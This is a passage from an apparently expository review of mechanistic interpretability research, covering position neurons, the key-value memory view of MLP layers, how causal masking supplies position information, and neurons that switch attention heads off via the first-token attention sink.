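The correction for chance also makes position neurons less likely to count as universal, because random mixtures of neurons in an early layer of GPT-2 may follow position too. If a quarter of a mixture's variance follows the same curve as a position neuron, the two have a correlation of 0.5. A position neuron with a perfect counterpart would then have an excess of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, just short of universal. The 20 examples passed despite the correction, but we can't tell how many other position neurons it excluded, because Gurnee and colleagues show the baseline for all neurons together and not for position neurons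 separately.

Nandan and colleagues found that in their GPT-2 small models, universal neurons in the earliest and latest layers were more likely to remain universal during training than those in layers 2 to 5. Position neurons may also be relatively stable, since they lie mostly in the more stable early layers, but the study didn't single them out. Its checkpoints would be well suited to testing whether oscillating neurons always appear late.

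Gurnee and colleagues find it somewhat surprising that GPT-2 has position neurons. The model already learns a separate vector for each position, and training could put a position neuron's output directly into that vector, with less variation from text to text. However, the first attention layer also reads the position vectors, whereas a neuron's output reaches only later layers. A neuron could therefore supply position information to later layers without affecting the first attention heads, which might explain why the model has position neurons.

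### Position neurons and the memory account of MLP layers

The view of MLP layers as memories for text, which Voita and colleagues dispute, comes mainly from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, who write an MLP layer without its biases as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Each row of K holds one neuron's input weights, called a key, and the matching row of V holds its output weights, called a value. This equation holds for every neuron because it only restates how an MLP layer works. The substantive claim is that the keys match text and the values favor likely next tokens.

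To test the claim about keys, Geva and colleagues took 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they collected the 25 passages that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students to describe any pattern that occurred in at least three. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. But this procedure was very unlikely to reveal a position neuron. The researchers had cut the training text into sentences, so they could not have observed a neuron switching on after 500 tokens. They also asked the students to classify patterns as repeated wording or shared topics, which left no category for position. And because they sampled only ten neurons per layer, they could easily have missed an uncommon type.

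Voita and colleagues dispute both halves of the claim. Their argument about keys is strong, since a neuron whose activity is the same at a given position in prose, mathematics and code is not matching a pattern in the text. They also argue that the output weights of strong position neurons, which are their values, don't seem to favor any meaningful set of words. This argument is weaker, because the same is true of many neurons in lower layers. Geva and colleagues compared the word each neuron's value favored most with the word that followed the passage activating that neuron most strongly. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, and matched in at most 3.5 percent of cases in higher layers (chance would give 0.0004 percent). They suggested that the lower layers may represent words differently from the final layer, so their values can't be translated directly into words. GPT-2's position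 neurons are also in early layers.

The objection therefore shows that the memory account doesn't describe every neuron, but the account could still describe most of them. Voita and colleagues confirm that it fits some. In the 66B model, they found 5,351 neurons that each detect one word or a few variants of it. These neurons promote likely next words, though most also suppress the word they detect. One could broaden the account by allowing a key to match anything in the residual stream, including position. Position neurons would then count as memories too, but the account would no longer be a claim about language and would do little more than restate the equation.

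Researchers still use the key-value reading. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, treated each neuron as a feature and compared neurons with features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break activations into simpler parts. In the five models they tested, including Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2, the two kinds of feature scored in a similar range on a standard set of measures. This is a good reason to keep studying individual neurons, but it has little bearing on the objection, because none of the measures concerns position. They cover, for example, whether features reveal the sentiment of a passage or the first letter of a word, and whether a language model can summarize what activates them.

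It would help more to know where the outputs of position neurons go. Voita and colleagues and Gurnee and colleagues both identified these neurons by their activity, but neither group traced which later components use them. The model's weights contain some of the answer. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) scores the connection between any component that writes to the residual stream and any later one that reads from it. For two neurons, the score is the absolute cosine between the first one's output weights and the second one's input weights. Computing all the scores for GPT-2 small takes 15 seconds on a consumer graphics card. The scores would show whether the position neurons connect most strongly to attention heads, to other neurons or directly to the choice of the next word. Only the last of these would fit the memory account.

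## Do position neurons depend on how the model is told about position?

Position neurons seem redundant in GPT-2 and OPT, which already receive position vectors at the input. The neurons might give later layers position information without affecting the first attention heads. They might also restore the position signal, since what each layer adds to the residual stream may obscure the original vectors. Or some might be by-products whose outputs no later component uses. To test these ideas, researchers would have to remove position neurons and measure the effect on later layers. Neither Voita and colleagues nor Gurnee and colleagues, who studied GPT-2, did this.

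Voita and colleagues did test a simpler idea, that position neurons exist only because there are position vectors for them to read.

### Training without position vectors

They trained two models of OPT's 125M design on the same web text for 300,000 batches, one with position vectors and one without. Both developed many neurons with strong positional patterns. But the model without position vectors had no oscillating neurons and relied on more general patterns, such as whether a token comes before or after a certain point.

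Voita and colleagues ran the experiment to confirm their hypothesis that models without position encoding use position neurons to represent position. The result shows that position neurons can develop without position vectors, but not that later layers use these neurons. It also comes from a single pair of models. The model without position encoding might have developed oscillating neurons if it had trained for longer than 300,000 batches, since the standard model had none after 150,000. But there is a reason to expect this difference between the models, based on how position information reaches the neurons when nothing supplies it directly.

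### How the causal mask reveals position

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that one attention head and one MLP layer are enough to recover absolute position. Their construction uses three coordinates of the residual stream. The first is 1 for every token, the second is 1 for BOS and 0 for all other tokens, and the third starts at 0 and will hold the result.

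The head's keys read only the first coordinate, so all keys are the same. Whatever the query is, every available token gets the same score, and softmax gives each of them equal weight. At position n, counting BOS as position 1, the causal mask leaves n tokens available, so each weight is 1/n. The head's values read only the second coordinate, so BOS contributes 1 and the other tokens contribute nothing:

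output = (1/n) × (1 + 0 + … + 0) = 1/n

The head writes this number to the third coordinate, where neurons in the same layer can read it. A neuron with an input weight of 100 on that coordinate and a bias of −1 computes

activation = ReLU(100/n − 1)

This is 9 at position 10, 1 at position 50, and zero from position 100 onwards, so the neuron is active only before position 100. Reversing both signs makes the neuron active only after position 100, and changing the bias moves the cut-off.

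A neuron that reads only this signal can switch at most once, because 1/n falls steadily along the text. An oscillating neuron would have to be in a later layer and combine several threshold neurons, roughly one for each time it switches. Learned position vectors can swing back and forth along a single direction, which one neuron can read. This would explain why Voita and colleagues found oscillating neurons only in the model with position vectors. The explanation is a conjecture, because Voita and colleagues didn't examine what their neurons read. A real model also has many heads, some of which may produce position signals of other shapes.

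*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) describes what transformers can compute in terms of simple programs that count tokens. Without positional information, these programs can't determine whether a string of identical symbols has an even length, but they can if they have access to a signal that repeats at regular intervals. An oscillating neuron could provide such a signal. The proof concerns strings of unlimited length, so it doesn't rule out a workaround in a model that reads at most 2,048 tokens.

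The 1/n signal is also much less precise late in a text. Between positions n and n + 1, it changes by 1/(n(n + 1)), which is about 0.009 between positions 10 and 11, 0.0001 between 100 and 101, and 0.000001 between 1,000 and 1,001. In bfloat16, a number format commonly used in training, 1/1000 and 1/1001 round to the same value. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that suitable weights exist for a wide enough MLP layer to recover every position exactly, but their theorem does not show that training finds those weights.

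### What models without position encoding learn

*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, by Haviv, Ram and colleagues, describes a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained without position encoding on passages of 1,024 tokens. The researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to predict each token's position from the vectors at each layer. At the input, the probe did no better than chance. Within four layers it could estimate position, and by the middle of the model it was about as accurate as a probe trained on a model with learned position vectors. Its predictions became less precise later in the passage, as we would expect if they depended on something like 1/n.

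These models performed almost as well without position encoding, with a perplexity on the Pile of 13.10, compared with 13.05 with learned position vectors. Haviv and colleagues then repeated the comparison with models that fill in missing words and have no causal mask. These models had a perplexity of 147 without position encoding and about 4 with it. This is strong evidence that the causal mask makes up for the missing encoding.

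They also tried to show that the model uses its information about position. When they shuffled the tokens before the one to be predicted, the average loss rose from about 4 to about 11, roughly what random guessing among the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give (about 10.8). But this shows only that the model is sensitive to order. A model that tracked which words stand next to each other, without representing absolute position, would also do badly on shuffled text.

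Kazemnejad and colleagues have some evidence that trained models use absolute position only as an intermediate step. Once the stream at each token contains its position, a later head can compute distances. For example, if the query at position n contains (−n, 1) and the key at position m contains (1, m), their dot product is m − n. The researchers trained models with about 107 million parameters on short tasks such as copying and addition, and compared attention patterns across position encodings. Models without encoding had patterns most like those of models with T5's relative encoding, which adds a learned number to each attention score according to the distance between the tokens. Their patterns were least like those of models with absolute or rotary encoding. If language models do the same, position neurons could help even heads that need only the distance between two tokens. However,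 similar attention patterns don't reveal how the heads compute distance, and these tasks involved much shorter sequences than language models handle.

### A position signal before training

The construction with BOS needs a marked token and suitable weights. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, found that a model can carry a position signal without either. They fed random vectors to transformers with random weights and no position encoding, and trained only a probe. The probe could estimate position, and did better when the model had more layers.

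The signal comes from averaging. In an untrained model, attention scores are all close to zero, so each head spreads its attention almost evenly over the available tokens. The average of many independent random vectors is smaller than the average of a few, because their differences cancel out. Chi and colleagues derived the variance of each coordinate of the attention layer's output at position n:

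variance = d²σ⁴ / n

Here d is the length of the residual stream and σ is the standard deviation of the initial weights. With the paper's values of d = 768 and σ = 0.02, the variance of what attention adds is 0.094 at the first token and 0.00018 at the 512th. The token's own vector has a variance of 0.0004 everywhere, so attention's contribution is much larger than the token's own vector at the start of the text but smaller at the end. Rescaling the stream to a standard size removes the difference in overall size but preserves the difference in this ratio, so later layers can still use it. Without a causal mask, every token averages over the whole text and the variance is the same everywhere.

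Chi and colleagues then checked a model trained on web text without position encoding. Its lowest layer still had nearly even attention and a variance that fell with position, but higher layers departed from the theory. So these models have some information about position before any training. That isn't enough to produce a neuron devoted to position, because a neuron with random weights would respond to a mixture of position and other information in the residual stream.

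*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) attributes position information to the similarity between the vectors of nearby tokens. Averaging could also produce this similarity. An even average at position 501 includes the same 500 tokens as the average at position 500, plus one more, so the two are almost the same, while an average at position 5 has little in common with either.

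Trained models also have heads that average broadly for reasons unrelated to position. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) found first-layer heads in GPT-2 small that attend about equally to all earlier tokens, and others whose attention falls off slowly with distance. Six of the slowly decaying heads together form a rough summary of the surrounding text. Neurons in the same layer use this summary, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. GPT-2 has position vectors, so this doesn't show what a model without them would do. But if training favors such heads because they reveal the style or subject of a text, it may also produce a position signal as a side effect.

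### Rotary models

Rotary models, the most common kind today, receive no position vectors, but their neurons could still get position from the causal mask in the way just described. If so, they might have threshold neurons but few oscillating ones, like the model Voita and colleagues trained without position vectors. However, attention heads in rotary models can already take distance into account, so training may be less likely to produce position neurons at all.

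*Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied small six-layer models on an artificial task in which the model had to classify the distance between two special words in a sequence. The rotary model reached 92.6 percent accuracy. The model without position encoding reached only 3.5 percent, so it couldn't work out distances accurately from whatever information the mask provided. The rotary model relied mostly on one head in the first layer, and switching that head off lowered accuracy by about 60 percent.

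Gu and colleagues tested where models store position by subtracting the original position vectors from the activations at each layer and comparing the damage with that from subtracting random vectors of the same size. Subtracting the position vectors did consistently more damage in a model with absolute encoding, but in a hybrid with both absolute and rotary encoding, the difference disappeared after the second layer. The researchers concluded that rotary encoding suppresses explicit position directions in the activations and moves the information into the query and key weights.

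The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. It shows that the hybrid model stops depending on its original position vectors, but not that position neurons are absent. The researchers subtracted only the original vectors. If neurons in the first two layers had used those vectors to write the position in new directions, removing the originals later would do no special harm, even though the stream still contained absolute position. The task also depended only on distance, so preserving absolute position would have been of little use.

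In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) trained six-layer encoders, which are models that use the text on both sides of each token. They then predicted each token's absolute position with linear probes, which can detect information along any direction in the activations. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in position that the probe explains. With rotary encoding, R² was between 0.06 and 0.32, depending on the layer. With learned position vectors, it was between 0.82 and 0.99 in the first five layers but fell to 0.24 or 0.34 in the last (the paper gives both figures).

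The researchers chose encoders because they have no causal mask from which to infer position. Their results therefore show how little information about absolute position rotary encoding preserves by itself. A rotary language model that predicts the next token has a causal mask, so it could contain much more of this information.

None of these studies directly shows how many position neurons rotary models have. Voita and colleagues' counts and Gurnee and colleagues' search in GPT-2 don't cover rotary models, and the two rotary studies above measured heads and whole vectors, not individual neurons. Applying the mutual-information test to Pythia would help, and because Pythia was trained with several seeds, it would also show whether any position neurons recur across them. The test relies on inactive neurons being exactly zero, as they are in OPT. Neurons in Pythia and Llama use smooth activation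 functions and are almost never exactly zero, so researchers would first need another way to define when a neuron is active.

### Position within a line or sentence

The rotary encoder that Lequeu and colleagues tested did much better when the probe instead predicted how far a token was through its sentence or other short segment. R² reached 0.73, compared with 0.80 for learned position vectors. Position in a sentence is more useful for predicting words than position in a 512-token passage, and a model can derive it from punctuation and grammar.

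The character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a clearer example. Like OPT's oscillating neurons, they divide a scale into overlapping ranges, but their scale restarts at each line break. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions that hold the count, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break.

Claude's method of computing the count resembles the 1/n construction, with the last line break in the role of BOS. For the first several tokens of a line, certain heads in the first layer attend only to the line break. After that, their attention spreads over recent tokens. While a head attends to the break, it adds to the stream an estimate based on how many tokens it can cover this way and an average token length of about four characters. Once its attention moves off the break, it adds a larger estimate. The head also adjusts its estimate for tokens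 that are longer or shorter than average.

Each head switches at a different distance from the line break, so several together give a much finer count than one. The combined output of five first-layer heads predicts the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. Attention heads affected the count about four times as much as MLP layers. So the resulting features look like position neurons, but neurons do only a small part of the counting.

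Other heads then compare the count with the length of earlier lines to detect when a line is nearly full. The researchers disrupted this by inserting the characters "@@", which mark the start of a section in files that list changes to code. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break then attended to "@@" as well, and the model became less likely to break the line in the right place.

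T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for similar representations in open models. The researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents into lines of up to 150 characters and trained linear probes to predict the number of characters since the last line break. The best layer of each model gave these results:

| Model | Best layer | R² |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-160M | 3 | 0.74 |
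| Pythia-410M | 6 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 |

GPT-2 is the only model in the table that receives absolute position vectors, and it has the lowest score. It is also poor at predicting line breaks. Even the largest GPT-2 got only 19.7 percent right, compared with 63.8 percent for the much smaller Pythia-410M. T-Tech suggests that training data matters most, since some models see more text with fixed line widths than others. The comparison can't separate the effect of training data from that of position encoding, but it does show that rotary models can represent position well when the text makes it useful.

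T-Tech also found features that respond most strongly at a particular distance from the line break. In Llama, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, the peaks of the 20 most position-sensitive features covered almost the whole line, though GPT-2's features were less distinct. This supports the main finding from Claude, but T-Tech did not intervene on the features, so we don't know whether the models use them. Every document also had the same line width, so a probe for characters since the last break could be measuring characters left until the next one, because the two always add up to roughly 150. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by using widths from 15 to 150 characters.

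Overlapping ranges don't appear for every ordered quantity. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar studied bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. They found features that divide up a scale when the model could compute the quantity locally from token identity. When the model had to combine information across positions or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. It is unclear how the character count fits this pattern, since it also requires adding up information from many tokens.

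The mutual-information test for position neurons would miss almost all of this. Line breaks fall at different token positions in different documents, so a neuron that counted characters perfectly would be active about equally often at every token position, and its score would be close to zero. Even if few Llama neurons passed the test, many could still track position within a line or sentence.

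## How does a neuron switch an attention head off?

An attention head's weights sum to one, so a head can't stop attending, but it can put nearly all its weight on the BOS token, which adds very little to its output. Gurnee and colleagues proposed that heads in GPT-2 switch off this way and that individual neurons control how much. An attention-deactivation neuron makes a head attend more to BOS, and an attention-activation neuron makes it attend less.

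### From the neuron to the head's output

Suppose a neuron has activation a at token d. It adds a · w_out to the residual stream there, and a head in a later layer computes its query from that stream. If we leave out layer normalization (the rescaling of the stream before each layer reads it), the query changes by a · W_Q w_out, and the score of each source token s changes by

δ_s = a (W_Q w_out) · k_s / √d_h

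If the score of BOS rises by more than the other scores, BOS gains attention weight and the other tokens together lose the same amount. The neuron writes only at token d, so it doesn't change the key or value of BOS. According to *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), sink neurons instead act at the first token and help give it its unusually large vector.

Attending to BOS reduces the head's output because the vector that BOS contributes, W_O v_BOS, is very short. In the median head of the GPT-2 medium model that Gurnee and colleagues examined, this vector is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. It is also the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about the text.

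### The sigmoid gate

We can write the head's output in a form that separates how much it passes on from what it passes on. Let S_BOS be the score of BOS, and let L be the log-sum-exp of the other scores:

L = log Σ exp(S_s), summing over all tokens except BOS

The share of attention left for the other tokens, which we can call the head's openness, is then

1 − A_BOS = exp(L) / (exp(L) + exp(S_BOS)) = sigmoid(L − S_BOS)

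where sigmoid(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)). If Ã_s is the weight that token s would get if BOS were absent, the head's output is

o_d = A_BOS W_O v_BOS + (1 − A_BOS) W_O Σ Ã_s v_s

When the BOS term is small enough to ignore, the head behaves like one that never attends to BOS, with its output multiplied by a number between zero and one. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derived this result in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* and noted that some newer models, such as Qwen3-Next, include an explicit gate of the same sigmoid form.

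For example, suppose BOS has a score of 2 and four other tokens each have a score of 1. BOS gets exp(2) / (exp(2) + 4 exp(1)), or 40 percent of the attention. If a neuron adds 3 to the BOS score and leaves the others alone, BOS gets 93 percent. Openness falls from 60 to 7 percent, so the other tokens' contribution shrinks almost ninefold. The same addition has very different effects in other circumstances:

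| Other tokens, each with score 1 | BOS score before | Openness before | Openness after adding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 60% | 7% |
| 4 | 5 | 7% | 0.4% |
| 500 | 2 | 99.5% | 90% |

A neuron can reduce a head's output only slightly if the head is already nearly closed. In a long text, many tokens with modest scores can together outweigh BOS, because L grows with the logarithm of their number. A neuron that closes a head near the start of a text may therefore barely affect it 500 tokens later, unless the head's queries already favor BOS strongly.

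The small BOS term also keeps the output from falling quite as far as the gate suggests. Suppose the other tokens' weighted average would give an output of length 1, and BOS gives a vector of length 1/19.4 at right angles to it. In the four-token example, the length of the head's output then falls about sevenfold, from 0.60 to 0.08.

### Is a head that attends to BOS really off?

The gate describes a true off switch only if what the head adds from BOS doesn't matter. Fu and colleagues tested this by setting the first token's value vector to zero in two Qwen3 models and measuring their average scores on nine benchmarks:

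| Model | Unchanged | Zeroed in every head | Zeroed only in heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.4 | 64.1 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.9 | 65.9 | 67.1 |

A head has a strong sink here if it gives the first token (BOS) more than 75 percent of its attention on average. In such heads, the value vector of BOS evidently isn't needed, which supports the idea that a head effectively does nothing when it attends to BOS.

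Zeroing every head lowered the smaller model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 75.4 to 50.3. Fu and colleagues also call this loss negligible, which is hard to accept. When heads that attend less often to the first token do attend to it, they seem to add something useful, perhaps a fixed vector that later layers rely on. Moving these heads' attention to the first token changes what they output as well as reducing it.

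A head may also have more than one sink. Fu and colleagues note that other tokens with little meaning can absorb spare attention too, in which case openness is one minus the total weight on all the sinks. A neuron could then close a head without much increasing the head's attention to BOS, so measuring BOS attention alone would underestimate the neuron's effect.

### When the neuron also redirects attention

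Gurnee and colleagues describe attention to BOS as scaling down the head's output while preserving the relative weights of the other tokens. This is true if only the BOS score changes, but a neuron changes the query, which affects every score. The ratio between the weights of two other tokens s and t is exp(S_s − S_t), so the relative weights stay the same only if the change in the query shifts the scores of all the other tokens by the same amount (δ_s = δ_t for every s and t).

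Suppose that in the four-token example the neuron adds 3 to the BOS score and 1 to the score of one other token. BOS still gets about 90 percent of the attention, but the token that gained 1 now gets 48 percent of the remaining attention, up from 25 percent. The neuron has mostly switched the head off, but it has also changed how the remaining attention is divided.

How often this happens depends on how the keys are arranged. Fu and colleagues plotted queries and keys in two dimensions for several models with ordinary attention and found that the queries cluster near the first token's key, while the other keys are far from it. Moving the query toward the BOS key would then separate BOS from all the other tokens, which a clean switch requires. But a two-dimensional plot can hide a lot of variation among the other keys.

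*Beyond the Sink Token* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, makes the condition more precise. It splits each token's key into a component along the direction of the sink's key and a remainder. If the query moves along this direction, each token's score changes in proportion to that component. So the tokens other than the sink keep their relative weights if their components are equal, even if their remainders differ.

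Before the head reads the stream at token d, layer normalization subtracts the average of the stream's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. The neuron's effect on the scores therefore depends on the size of its contribution relative to the rest of the stream. A large contribution also increases the standard deviation, which shrinks the rest of the query. For example, if a neuron adds a vector half as long as the existing stream and at right angles to it, the part of the query that comes from everything else shrinks by about 11 percent. The scores that part produces move closer together, which makes attention slightly more even.

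Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that this indirect effect can be a neuron's main effect. They studied entropy neurons, which sit in the last layer and change how confident a model is in its prediction without much changing which word it favors. These neurons write in directions that have almost no direct influence on the choice of word, but their large outputs change the scale of the final normalization. When the researchers held that scale fixed, much of the effect of six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small disappeared, while the effects of 100 randomly chosen neurons hardly changed. Gurnee and colleagues didn't separate out this indirect effect for deactivation neurons, so part of the effect they measured on attention could come from normalization.

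### Finding candidates from the weights

To find neurons that might control a given head, Gurnee and colleagues used only the model's weights and the head's BOS key. They scaled each neuron's output weights to length 1 and computed

h = w_out · W_Qᵀ k_BOS

The vector W_Qᵀ k_BOS, which we can call the head's off direction, is the direction in the residual stream that raises the head's BOS score most. A large positive h means the neuron's output points along this direction, so its activation should increase attention to BOS. A large negative h suggests an attention-activation neuron.

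GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons and 384 heads, so some neurons will score well by chance. Gurnee and colleagues compared the distribution of scores with the distribution for random unit vectors. In a stream with 1,024 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and a given off direction is typically about 0.03, and the highest of 98,304 would be about 0.14. If a neuron's output weights have a much higher cosine than that, chance is an unlikely explanation.

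Even so, a high score doesn't show that a neuron closes the head. The score leaves out how active the neuron gets and how long its output weights really are. In GPT-2 medium, where d_h is 64, the neuron changes the BOS score by

δ_BOS = a ‖w_out‖ h / (8s)

where s is the standard deviation of the residual stream at that token. A well-aligned neuron that is rarely active or has small output weights would have little effect.

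The score h also accounts only for BOS. If a neuron raises the attention scores of all tokens by the same amount, h may be large even though attention doesn't change. A better score would subtract the average effect on the other tokens' keys, but those keys vary with the text, so researchers would have to run the model to compute it. Finally, off directions differ in length between heads, so a neuron's h scores for two heads aren't directly comparable.

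### Testing a candidate by path ablation

Gurnee and colleagues used path ablation to test how their main example, neuron 3594 in layer 4, affects head 0 in layer 5. (Layers, heads and neurons are numbered from zero.) They chose this neuron because it scored highest for that head among the neurons in layer 4. At a given token, they removed the neuron's contribution from the head's input but left it in place for every other component. They then compared the head's attention to BOS and the length of its output vector with those in the unmodified model.

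Deleting the neuron's whole output at that token would have had the same effect on this head, because no other component comes between the neurons of layer 4 and the heads of layer 5. Path ablation makes a difference when a connection skips a layer, because it leaves out the indirect effects of components in between, which could respond to the deletion and change the head's input. The researchers also used only tokens from the second half of each text, because short contexts can produce spurious effects. Judging by the gate, one reason may be that L is small when few other tokens are present, so even a weak push can move a lot of attention.

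The results matched the prediction. Where the neuron was active, deleting its contribution reduced the head's attention to BOS and increased the norm of the head's output. The neuron must therefore have been increasing attention to BOS and reducing the output norm.

Gurnee and colleagues give five more examples from the same model, including both deactivation and activation neurons. Neurons 411, 1625 and 2335 in layer 14 act on head 8 in layer 15. Neuron 2509 in layer 19 acts on head 4 in layer 20. Neuron 2114 in layer 20 acts on head 7 in layer 22, skipping layer 21.

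An activation neuron works the same way with the sign reversed. It lowers the BOS score relative to other tokens' scores, which raises the head's openness. If a head's queries favor BOS by default, as they seem to in models with strong sinks, such a neuron could turn on a head that would otherwise stay off.

This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, because the weights predict the direction of the effect and deleting the connection confirms it. It shows much less about how common the mechanism is. The examples cover six neurons and four heads, and Gurnee and colleagues chose the main example for its high score. Path ablations for neurons with average scores would show how well h predicts a neuron's real effect, but they don't report any.

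### Do these neurons recur across training runs?

Gurnee and colleagues describe these neurons in a section whose title includes the phrase "universal functional roles", and their abstract lists deactivating attention heads among these roles. But all six examples come from one model, labeled a. The paper doesn't report whether models b to e have counterparts, or whether any of the six passes the activation-based test for universality. The journal version, published a few months after the preprint, has the same examples and adds no test in the other models.

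The researchers tested other kinds of neurons in more models. They counted neurons that promote or suppress groups of words in all five GPT-2 medium models, and the numbers changed with depth in much the same way in each. They found similar results in five Pythia models with between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They also repeated the entropy neuron analysis in GPT-2 small. Of the three kinds of neurons, attention-deactivation neurons therefore have the weakest evidence of being universal.

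Later work has partly addressed this limitation for entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues found them in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B as well as GPT-2. They searched each model for neurons whose output weights point mostly in directions with almost no direct effect on the choice of word, then checked whether the neurons' effect depended on the final normalization. Because this search doesn't match activations across models, it works in any model, however it splits text into tokens.

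Nobody seems to have published a similar replication for attention-deactivation neurons. Nandan and colleagues removed all the universal neurons of GPT-2 small together, so their ablations don't test this family separately. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied the opposite connection, from attention heads to neurons. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, they found heads that activate a word-predicting neuron only in certain contexts. For example, one head activates the neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as". This shows that connections between single heads and single neurons can be meaningful in more than one model family, but it doesn't show that neurons switch heads off in those models.

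The weight score would make a replication fairly easy. The residual streams of two models have no axes in common, but h is a dot product computed within one model, so its value doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Researchers could compute the scores in all five GPT-2 medium models and check whether each has neurons far outside the random baseline, without matching neurons or heads across models. Path ablation of the neurons with the highest scores would then show whether they work the same way in each model. This approach could also find neurons that the correlation test misses because they have the same effect but respond to different inputs.

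### How much difference does one neuron make?

Gurnee and colleagues measured a neuron's effect on one head's attention and on the length of that head's output vector. They don't report how deleting the connection affects the model's predictions, so we don't know whether any of the six neurons makes the model noticeably better or worse at predicting text.

An experiment by Stolfo and colleagues gives some idea of what switching a head off completely can do. They forced chosen induction heads in GPT-2 small to attend only to the first token, a method they call BOS ablation, and measured the effect on an entropy neuron in the last layer. Induction heads help a model continue a repeated passage by finding what came next the first time. Each test text was a sequence of 100 tokens repeated once, so these heads could help predict the second half.

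Switching off one of the three strongest induction heads through BOS substantially lowered the entropy neuron's average activation. Switching off either of the other two alone made little difference, but switching off all three brought the neuron's activation almost down to its level before the repetition began. So switching off a head can have a large effect on later components, but the size of the effect depends on the head and on whether other heads have the same function.

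A deactivation neuron would usually have a smaller effect than this, since it changes the head's attention without forcing all of it to BOS. Many heads may also be dispensable. Fu and colleagues cite work in which zeroing more than a quarter of a model's heads preserved its accuracy. If a deactivation neuron controls a dispensable head, even a large change in the head's attention might hardly affect predictions.

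On the other hand, deleting one neuron's connection could make its role look smaller than it is. In the journal version of their paper, Gurnee and colleagues warn that ablating single neurons can mislead when several similar neurons work together or when neurons cancel each other out. The three neurons that act on head 8 in layer 15 could be such a group. If two of them each raise the BOS score by 2 and the head is nearly off, removing either one may leave it nearly off, while removing both would turn it on. Gurnee and colleagues show the effect of each neuron separately, so this possibility remains untested.

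### A single neuron or a shared direction?

This mechanism doesn't require a dedicated neuron, because the head's query depends on how far the residual stream extends along the head's off direction, regardless of which components contributed to it. Neurons, earlier attention heads, the token's initial vector and, in GPT-2, the position vector can all contribute. The head's own query bias, a constant that GPT-2 adds to every query, can also raise the BOS score.

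Experiments on keys in image-and-text models support this view. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that some image tokens become sinks because their keys point in the same direction as the key of the text's sink. Removing this direction from those tokens' keys reduced their share of the attention within the image to zero, while removing a random direction changed nothing. Eight random image tokens received 91 to 97 percent of that attention when given the sink's key direction, compared with at most 9 percent when given a random key of the same length. *Beyond the Sink Token* reports that copying only the sink's key to another token attracted attention to that token, but copying only the value did not.

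These experiments show that a single direction among the keys is enough to attract a head's attention, but not which components turn the query toward it. Deactivation neurons are supposed to do that, but the image studies didn't include a search for neurons.

In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) provides some evidence about the query side. He examined the 5 percent of directions in LLaMA2's residual stream that have the least direct influence on the next word. Removing these directions from the BOS token's stream made predictions much worse, because the sink depends on them. But swapping their contents at every token except BOS with those from unrelated texts did no special harm.

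If the text-dependent signals that switch heads off were concentrated in the same directions, the swap should have sent many heads the wrong signals. So these signals probably lie in other directions of the residual stream. This is plausible because a head reads BOS through W_K and the current token through W_Q, and the two matrices can read from different directions. Many heads may share one sink vector while each has its own direction for switching off. Switching off several heads at once would then require several neurons, or one neuron whose output points partly along each of those directions.

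In their preprint, Gurnee and colleagues took the small number of universal neurons as evidence that "individual neurons are not the appropriate unit of analysis" for most of what a network does. They dropped this remark from the journal version, although the numbers hadn't changed.

A direct test would compare two ablations on the same head. The first would remove a single neuron's contribution to the head's input. The second would replace the input's entire component along the off direction with its average over many texts. If the two had similar effects on attention to BOS, the neuron would account for most of the control, and calling it a switch would be justified. If the second had a much larger effect, the neuron would be one of many contributors to the signal.

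## What makes the first token a place where attention can rest?

A head can switch off by attending to the first token only if that token's key matches the head's queries better than other keys do and its value adds almost nothing to the output. An ordinary word would rarely meet both conditions, yet whatever word comes first can usually serve as an attention sink. In the models that researchers have examined closely, early layers detect which token is first and add a very large, nearly constant vector to it. In some models, one or two neurons contribute most of that vector.

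### Massive activations

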